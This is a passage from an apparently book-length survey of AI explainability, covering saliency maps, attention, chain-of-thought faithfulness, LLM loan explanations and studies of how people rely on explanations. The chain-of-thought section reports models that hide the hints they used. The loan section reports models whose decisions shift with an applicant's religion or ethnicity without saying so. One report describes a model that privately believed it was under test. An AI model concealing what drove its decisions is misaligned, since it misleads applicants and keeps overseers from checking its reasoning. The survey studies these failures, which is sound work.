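Once someone suspects that a tag in a photograph affects the network's output, they can easily test this by adding the tag to a photograph. Without such an experiment, people tend to judge a map by whether it highlights something sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how unreliable this is. The first check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can memorise the training images but only guess about new ones. In both cases, a map that explains what the network has learned should change.

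Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both.

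The results for Integrated Gradients were less clear. A bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel values had changed completely, which a person looking at the map could easily miss. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that an outline also persisted with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse discovery. That discovery still holds because the edited photographs also support it.

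*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the checks and ran a version with pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. A picture with a single object on a plain background is a weaker test, because almost any map will highlight the object. The paper still accepts the principle that a map must depend on the model.

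Researchers still use the first check. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, randomizing the network's last stage and output layer made Grad-CAM's maps almost uniform. Passing the check shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

Doctors have reason to want saliency maps, because a radiologist can compare the coloured area with the place where she sees disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the two agree. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to provide a human benchmark. The researchers tested seven saliency methods and counted only images in which the network had found the condition, so its missed diagnoses did not lower the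 maps' scores.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its maps overlapped with the reference outlines about a quarter less, on average, than the human benchmark did. Their brightest point also fell inside the outline 29% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions, with 76% less overlap, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places. For two conditions, however, the maps overlapped with the reference outlines significantly more than the second group of radiologists' outlines did.

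Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists for *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one measure, Grad-CAM's maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as other radiologists' gaze did.

Neither study shows whether the maps are faithful. Saporta and colleagues point out that a misplaced map may be caused by the saliency method or by the network. For example, their network recognised tubes, wires and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of patients with devices.

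In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 scan images from 233 patients. It correctly classified 95% of pituitary tumours, but the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour in only 7% of those images. Earlier research had shown that other parts of these scans reveal the tumour type, partly because of how people selected the images. A map that points away from the tumour might therefore accurately describe a network that uses the wrong evidence.

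Akter and colleagues then trained a second network to give consistent maps when an image is flipped or cropped. Over all three tumour types, the share of maps with their brightest point inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Results on the three faithfulness tests were mixed, with one improving, one worsening and one staying the same. The evidence therefore shows only that the maps look more medically plausible. A hospital that judged the second network by its maps alone would conclude, without enough evidence, that it had gained a better explanation.

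### The dispute over attention

For text, researchers long hoped to read an explanation directly from the network. Many networks use *attention*, a mechanism that weights the parts of the input. In the networks that started the dispute, the computer goes through a text word by word and stores a state hₜ, a list of numbers, at each word t. Attention gives each state a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction then depends on the weighted sum

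h = Σ αₜhₜ

It is easy to colour each word by its weight, and Du and colleagues counted attention among the explanations built into a model.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on tasks such as classifying film reviews and medical records. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a set of newsgroup messages. In one negative review, most of the attention was on the word "waste", but quite different weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction.

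This can happen because each weight belongs to a state, and the state at "was" also contains information from the surrounding words. The network may therefore get much the same evidence from either place. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the agreement for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the finding of weak agreement but objected to the second test, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time without showing that a trained network would ever produce such weights. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. On two news datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so they considered those datasets useless for settling the question.

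They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. The adversarial weights came from a network that they had trained to predict like the original while distributing its attention differently. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
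|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, since another model can use them. The adversarial weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks, but they worked just as well on the anaemia records, so on at least that task two different accounts of which words mattered had equal support. Weights that help on average over a dataset may also mislead about a single text.

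*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the purpose of the dispute. If the goal is to rank the input words faithfully for a developer, researchers could use methods designed for that, such as gradients. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still said the dispute was unlikely to end soon.

Attention has since become common in image models too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of map, including plain attention, for a network that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed parts of each scan, starting with those the map rated highest, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. Lower scores mean a more faithful map. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, last-layer attention 0.407 and removing parts at random 0.512.

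Grad-CAM does better partly because it explains a particular answer, whereas an attention map is the same whether the doctor asks about "malignant" or "benign". When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three answers, its score worsened to 0.475. The results also depended on how they removed parts of the scan. When they painted those parts black, Grad-CAM scored about the same as random removal (0.347 and 0.355), probably because the network had never seen scans with black patches. The network was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate one.

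### Rationales, concepts and prototypes

Other techniques change the model so that the explanation is part of how it works. With an *extracted rationale*, one part of the system selects a few phrases from a text, and another part makes the prediction from those phrases alone. If a lender's system selects only "lost my job in March" from an applicant's letter, the rest of the letter can affect the prediction only by influencing which phrase the first part selects. During training, the two parts may also learn a code in which selecting a comma leads to a refusal. The rationale also doesn't show how the second part used the phrase.

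*Concept activation vectors* test whether a network relies on an idea that people can name. To find out whether smudges make the payslip network suspicious, an auditor collects payslips with and without smudges and records the network's internal numbers for each. She fits a boundary between the two groups. The direction v that crosses the boundary towards the smudged payslips represents the concept. She then calculates

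concept score = share of flagged payslips for which ∇S · v > 0

where ∇S is the gradient of the "altered" score with respect to those internal numbers. A score of 0.9 means that, for 90% of flagged payslips, a small step towards "smudged" raises suspicion. She should repeat the test with randomly chosen groups, because they also produce a direction. The test can find only concepts that somebody thought of, and it describes a group of payslips instead of explaining one applicant's result.

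A *concept bottleneck model* has to base its prediction on named concepts. One part estimates each concept from the image, and another uses those estimates to make the prediction. For payslips, the concepts might be "pay figure in a different typeface" and "employer's name missing". This gives the applicant a claim she can contest. If the typeface is the same throughout, an employee can correct that entry and rerun the prediction step. However, the developer needs training examples labelled for every concept, and the part that detects typefaces is still a black box.

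*Prototype networks*, such as the bird classifier that Rudin describes, score each class by how well the new image matches parts of training images:

score = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ

where sⱼ is the similarity between prototype j and the best-matching part of the new image, and wⱼ is that prototype's weight. An applicant could see that one corner of her payslip resembled a corner of a known forgery, but not whether the resemblance was in the numbers or in the blur of the scan.

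A review of lung cancer research, *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, recommends concept bottlenecks and prototypes over saliency maps where feasible. Its examples of concepts include spiky tumour edges and dead tissue. Doctors already use these concepts, which is a sensible reason to prefer such models in medicine. But each concept detector still needs its own test, because a model that reports spiky edges where there are none gives a clear but false explanation.

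### From one task to another

Saliency maps are still the most common form of explanation in medical imaging, according to *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models*, but their results vary greatly between tasks and networks. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network applied to three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. Poolpol and colleagues used the attention-based network proposed in the same study and found that Grad-CAM was among the most faithful methods. These results are compatible because the first test measured location and the second measured faithfulness, but we could not have predicted either result from the other.

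A new method can also do well on photographs and worse on scans. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) produces more detailed maps than Grad-CAM, but when the researchers removed the highlighted pixels from brain scans, it scored worse than most of the older methods. They found this only in the medical images. They suggest that removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing one solid patch, so the low score may be partly due to the test.

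Some techniques also can't be applied to other kinds of model or data. Grad-CAM needs feature maps arranged like the image, which boosted trees don't have. A list of concepts for lung tumours is useless for payslips. Even when a technique works on a new model, it needs to be tested again, because a map that passed the randomisation check on one network may fail it on another.

This makes such techniques a poor basis for a law covering all automated decisions. General laws require "the logic involved" or the main reasons for a decision, and a heat map provides neither. Mostowy observes that technical explanations often identify sets of pixels without connecting them to human concepts. Surgeons noticed the same gap in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where saliency maps scored lowest of the explanations tested. The maps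 showed which parts of an image the system focused on, but not "whether it's confident about its predictions".

*The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) discusses a lapsed Canadian bill that would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen argue that post hoc explanations often cannot meet such a standard, because several may fit the same prediction and none of them has to be the actual reason. A law that named Grad-CAM instead would avoid the vague wording, but it would not apply to the toy loan formula or to any other model without feature maps.

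### A narrow duty for a narrow technique

These methods can be much better suited to a specific duty. Suppose a regulator required providers of image classifiers to check whether their models rely on irrelevant marks, such as source tags, borders or hospital labels. The regulator would mainly need to know which parts of an image the model relies on, and a saliency map is meant to show this. The provider could then edit the image to confirm whether the model relies on a suspected mark.

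Lapuschkin and colleagues showed how to do this for a whole collection, using a program that groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. The program found four groups for the older model's horse pictures. The model used the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two it used the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

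The program also found a fault in the deep network that people had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The software adds a border to make pictures square, and the network recognised some aeroplanes by this border, which was usually plain blue like the sky. Changing how the software added the border strongly affected the network's output.

The payslip provider could run the same check and discover, for example, that its network counts the dark edge left by a particular scanner against a payslip. The check would be less useful for faults with no particular location, such as slightly low contrast across the whole page. The regulator should therefore require a classifier that gives the same answer with and without the irrelevant marks, and let the provider use maps or any other method to find them.

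## Can a language model explain a decision?

With a heat map, the applicant has to guess what was wrong with her payslip. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can write that the pay figure is in a different typeface. How far she can rely on that explanation depends on what made the decision. The language model may have processed her file, refused the loan and given its own reasons. Or other software may have refused the loan, for instance by applying the toy formula, with the language model only putting the refusal into words. She can't tell which from the letter. To check the explanation, someone has to compare it with whatever actually changes the language model's decisions or, if other software made the decision, with that software's rules. The second comparison is much easier when the rules are written down.

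Language models already play a part in benefits work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) cites a 2025 Georgetown University report in which language models turned the rules of SNAP (American food assistance) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) into code that was accurate but incomplete. It also cites a 2026 study which found that caseworkers followed a chatbot's answers to questions about SNAP. In both cases, a gap or mistake in the model's output could affect what an applicant hears, even if the model makes no decision. The hiring and lending tests described below are experiments, not records of real decisions.

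### Testing the reasons a model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. The model produces each word from the words before it, so the written steps can affect the answer, which an explanation added afterwards cannot do. But the text may leave out some of what affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

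Researchers test this by planting a cue. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they take open-ended questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, since a model is unlikely to guess the same wrong answer by accident. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

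acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that switched to the hint

Suppose a model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases. Its acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the model's answers.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The rate was often below 20%, the figure *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives for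 the study.

More recent tests suggest that the result depends a good deal on the kind of hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) separates simple hints, which state the answer in a block of data attached to the question, from complex ones, which yield the answer only after a calculation. The reasoning stayed informative when a model had to calculate to use the hint, presumably because it needed to write the calculation down. The study covered eleven models and used only questions that each model could answer unaided, because a model might otherwise follow a hint just because it was stuck. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this precaution roughly halved the share of complex hints the model followed.

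*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models and found that how often a model acknowledges a cue also varies with where the cue appears and how directly it states a preference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models mentioned the cue more often under every condition when they reasoned for longer, but the differences between conditions remained. A good result with one kind of cue therefore doesn't show that a lender's model would disclose a preference that reached it in another way.

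A model's written reasoning can also mention every relevant fact yet play no part in the decision. To test for this, researchers cut the reasoning short, remove steps or insert errors, and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that the written steps matter more on harder problems. A loan file with three yes-or-no facts is an easy problem, so a model might well reach its decision without needing the reasoning it writes.

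### Loan decisions with a missing reason

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and an applicant has more reason to worry about how facts in her own file affect the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in the decisions of seven models released in 2025. The models judged 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

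A language model first read 30 of the files for each task and suggested facts that might influence a decision. For each suggestion, the program wrote two versions of many files, one that emphasised the fact and one that removed or reversed it, and had the tested model decide on both. It then calculated

effect = approval rate with the fact − approval rate without it

The researchers counted the fact as an unstated influence if decisions changed in one direction more often than chance would explain and the model cited the fact as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

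In one pair of loan files, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application because the debts were too high for the income, and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither text gave religion as a reason. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The table shows the unstated influences on loan decisions:

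| Fact in the file | Models affected | Extra approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Good English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

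These effects are small and become visible only when somebody compares hundreds of pairs of files. An applicant who reads only her own refusal sees a sensible remark about debt.

Many other facts that changed the models' decisions did appear among the stated reasons. Of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed such facts most often. It mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, though, Grok often mentioned such facts only to dismiss them as irrelevant. The test counts a dismissal as a mention, so a model whose decision was affected by religion would pass as having disclosed it even if it wrote "religion is not a factor." *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found a similar mismatch in immigration decisions. The models wrote that gender should not influence the outcome, but they slightly favored women in a series of forced choices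 between candidates.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain facts. The method found 85% of these hidden preferences and did not flag preferences that the model stated openly. It is weaker in how it rewrites files, because a change meant to alter only one fact can alter others. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested facts, mostly because of this risk, but some of the remaining effects may still have a cause other than the one in the table. The researchers also leave it to users to decide whether an influence such as good English is a fault or a legitimate consideration.

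### Reading what the model does not write

Researchers can also look for missing reasons in a network's *activations*, the numbers that pass through it while it works. According to Lindsey, the most capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes this inspection more urgent. Anthropic's team also uses it to investigate what led a model to do something it should not have done.

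Activations are long lists of numbers that need translating before people can understand them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately. Leaving important information out of a description makes the numbers harder to rebuild, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

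These descriptions can contain information that the model left out of its answer. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also revealed user traits that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In a loan case, a description might show that the model had registered the applicant's religion even though its stated reasons concerned only her debts.

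But a model can register a fact without using it, so an investigator would still have to change the file and run the model again to establish that religion affected the decision. The training also does not directly reward faithfulness. The two copies could in principle come to use phrases that help them rebuild the numbers but mislead a human reader, much as the two halves of a rationale system can develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers it urgent to improve and evaluate such techniques as well as to use them.

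In practice, a lender that rents a language model usually receives only the text it generates, and would need the provider's help to see any activations. The applicant, who deals with the lender rather than the provider, has even less access.

### A true reason and a second refusal

When other software makes the decision, the language model's private reasoning matters much less, because anyone with access to the software can check the explanation against it. Arunkumar V did this for 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. The decisions came from seven rule systems. Four control access to computer resources, and three follow American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each language model saw the rules, the request and the refusal, and wrote a short explanation.

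In the housing example, a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home that it could live in. Under the rules, either fact is enough to refuse the application. The model Gemma-4-12B explains that the family's assets exceed the limit, cites the correct regulation and adds that this rules out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". The explanation is true but omits the home, so the family reduces its assets, applies again and receives a second refusal.

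Arunkumar V calls the missing quality *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval without changing what the person is asking for. For example, it doesn't help a student who wants one kind of grant to hear that she could have applied for another.

The rules themselves determine when one correct reason is enough. Here a *reason* means a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, the same logical sense that Marques-Silva and Huang use. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the person's reasons, and let C be the cited facts that she may change. Then

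the explanation offers recourse exactly when C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ

If C contains no facts from one of the reasons, those facts stay unchanged and still guarantee refusal. A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In the housing case, the two reasons are the assets and the home, which share no facts, so neither is enough alone.

The toy loan shows both outcomes. Suppose the lender's letter cites the applicant's late payment and high card use:

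| Lender's rule | Her reasons for refusal | Can changing the cited facts get her the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 70 | Late payment with high card use | Yes |
| Pass mark of 80 | Late payment with high card use; late payment with short time in job | Yes, because both reasons include the late payment |
| Pass mark of 70, plus a separate rule refusing anyone under two years in the job | Late payment with high card use; short time in job | No |

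The letter is equally true in every row. Six of the seven rule systems in the study resemble the last row. In each of the six, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that offered recourse. The exception was a policy for the programming site GitHub, where the reasons shared a fact about the person's role. Under the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible refusals had more than one reason. This counts every combination of facts once, however rare, so real applicants probably face several reasons less often.

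### Why checking for correctness misses the problem

In Arunkumar V's tests, checking whether an explanation named a rule that really led to the refusal did not show whether the explanation offered recourse when the refusal had several reasons. On those refusals, the check had an AUC of 0.49 across all 20 models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On refusals with one reason, it scored 0.93 for the smaller models. The explanation "your assets exceed the limit" passes the check whether or not the family also owns a home, so passing does not show which situation the family is in. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even after acting on them.

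Using another language model as a judge did not help when the question stayed the same. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks for correctness, and their marks had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When Arunkumar V instead asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation, the AUC was 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B. It was only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B, so a deployer would have to test its judge against the actual rules before relying on it.

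### Better models and better instructions

Stronger models write much more useful explanations. On the refusals selected for having several reasons, the five commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, offered recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models, which anyone can download, ranged from 44% to 97% in the larger group and from 23% to 70% in the smaller one. Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

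| Reasons for refusal | Smaller open models | Smaller open models told to name every rule | Open models reasoning at length | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The instruction in the third column is a single added sentence telling the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. It raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had room to improve, but the explanations became longer and usually included more facts unrelated to the refusal. Two open models that followed the instruction and reasoned at length scored 97% to 98% overall and 84% to 90% on refusals with four or more reasons.

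Arunkumar V told three of the models to state exactly what the person would need to change, but this barely affected the results. Removing the text of the rules lowered them sharply. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. A language model has to guess if a deployer asks it to explain a decision without showing it the rules.

The most reliable remedy was to have the software work out all the reasons and use the language model only to put them into words. Three open models given such a list of reasons offered recourse in 95% of cases on average.

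Even these figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts as a success if *some* change to the cited facts would work, whether or not the text describes that change. Arunkumar V also had three open models state what the person should change, then applied their advice exactly as written. It led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. In 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons, facts that a person cannot change, such as citizenship in the food assistance rules, were enough to guarantee refusal. An honest explanation in those cases would be that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether the models gave it.

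The experiment has two limits. A language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation, although its verdicts agreed with a human's on 95% of a sample of 200. The rule systems simplify the real regulations. Neither limit affects the logical condition, which follows from the rules alone.

Notices that no language model wrote can also leave out an important reason. Arunkumar V points out that a creditor can keep to the limit of four reasons suggested in the commentary on Regulation B and still omit the one that will cause the next refusal.

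### What the text proves

A fluent letter proves little to the applicant beyond what the lender has told her. That is somewhat useful, because she can dispute a reason based on a false record. But she cannot tell from the letter whether a reason is missing, because an incomplete explanation can be as well written as a complete one. It would help her more if the lender had to state whether it had listed every reason, and if it had tested the advised change in its software before sending the letter.

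A model's stated reasons can alert a regulator to possible discrimination, but they are less useful for ruling it out. If a model cites an applicant's religion as a ground for refusal, the regulator has a clear reason to investigate. But a model may still be using religion even if none of ten thousand explanations mention it. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations omitted religion in most of the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. To check for this, the regulator would have to submit pairs of files that differ only in religion and compare the decisions. If the lender uses written rules instead of a model, the regulator can have the lender's software list every reason for a sample of refusals and compare the list with the letters that applicants received.

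## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even a true and complete explanation does not help someone who misreads it. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on people standing in for applicants, people who review a model's output, and lawyers who judge whether an explanation is good enough.

### What applicants read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) used a case much like the toy loan. They trained a small neural network on FICO's home-equity credit data and presented it as a model that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of the score given to an applicant called Alex: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change with each fact. The researchers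 asked which facts had mattered most, whether a given fact had raised or lowered the score, what increasing that fact would do, and what Alex could change to score 50.

No single explanation answers all four questions. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed but rarely noticed when it left a question unanswered. Four used the SHAP attributions to predict what would happen if a feature increased, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important. The refused applicant in the toy case could make the same mistake. If the lender tells her only that lower card use would have got her the loan, she may conclude that card use lost her the most points.

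Showing all three explanations on one screen did not reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to pick a favourite and either ignore the others or read them as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

The researchers then tested two improved chatbots on 316 people online. One warned users when their question went beyond what the explanation could show, and the other also supplied an explanation that answered it. Afterwards, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

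| Help received | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short written note only | 67.6% right | 28.7% right | 16.4% right |
| Chatbot with warnings | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot with warnings and a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot users also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. But they spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so practice may account for part of the gain. A lender could apply the idea just by adding a sentence to its letter, such as "these reasons explain your score, but you cannot tell from them what would get you the loan".

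### Reassurance without understanding

Explanations can also make people feel more fairly treated. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people feel better informed, and people who felt better informed tended to judge the process fairer. In one study, explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Feeling fairly treated is good for the applicant only if the decision was fair. If the lender refused her because of a bank's error, that feeling may make her less likely to complain.

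A medical experiment shows that an explanation can convince people without informing them. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that researchers asked lay people and primary care providers to diagnose skin diseases with and without explained AI advice. The lay people became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether these were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way. A lender that tested its refusal letters by asking customers how convincing they were might therefore choose the vaguest one.

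### An early test of transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on people who use a model's output. The four experiments involved 3,800 people in total, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model, a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were practically the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

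People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary flats, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price instead of adjusting it.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and so priced this flat far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the formula could have helped them notice the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

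In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every flat before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, where the test statistics imply a fairly small gap of about 0.35 standard deviations. It largely disappeared again when the screen warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that people overlooked the odd flat because the formula gave them so much to look at. A lender's employee with a table of points might likewise check the addition and miss a late payment recorded on an account the applicant had just opened.

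### Following the model in loans and medicine

More recent studies test explanations of black boxes. For *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications each. They first decided alone, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their minds. The model was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the recommendation, while the other groups also had access to several explanations, including SHAP and counterfactuals.

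| Explanations shown with the recommendation | Correct final decisions | Agreement with the model | Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chatbot with set questions | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chatbot that also discussed the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chatbot based on a language model | 63% | 89% | 11% |

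The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in agreement could not. The last column measures *over-reliance*, which here means giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one. The model was wrong in only about three of the ten cases, so these figures rest on few decisions per person. Even so, all four explanation groups over-relied on the model significantly more than the control group did. People who used the language model over-relied the most. They also had the poorest grasp of which features influenced the model's answers, although they spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group.

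The explanations also had some benefit: when people were wrong at first and the model was right, those with the first chatbot switched to the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 35% in the control group. These gains roughly cancelled out the losses. The result also casts doubt on the flat experiments' suggested remedy of having staff make their own judgement first. Everyone in this study did so, and explanations still made them give up right answers.

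Medical students showed a similar pattern. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 students make 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. Another version of the paper, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), reports a gain of 6.3 points when the AI was right. On the first pair of figures, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. A hospital could therefore record better diagnoses overall while its staff caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

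The form of an explanation also matters, even to specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats in a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

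Some people may also ignore the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that its participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that some did not.

### Catching discrimination

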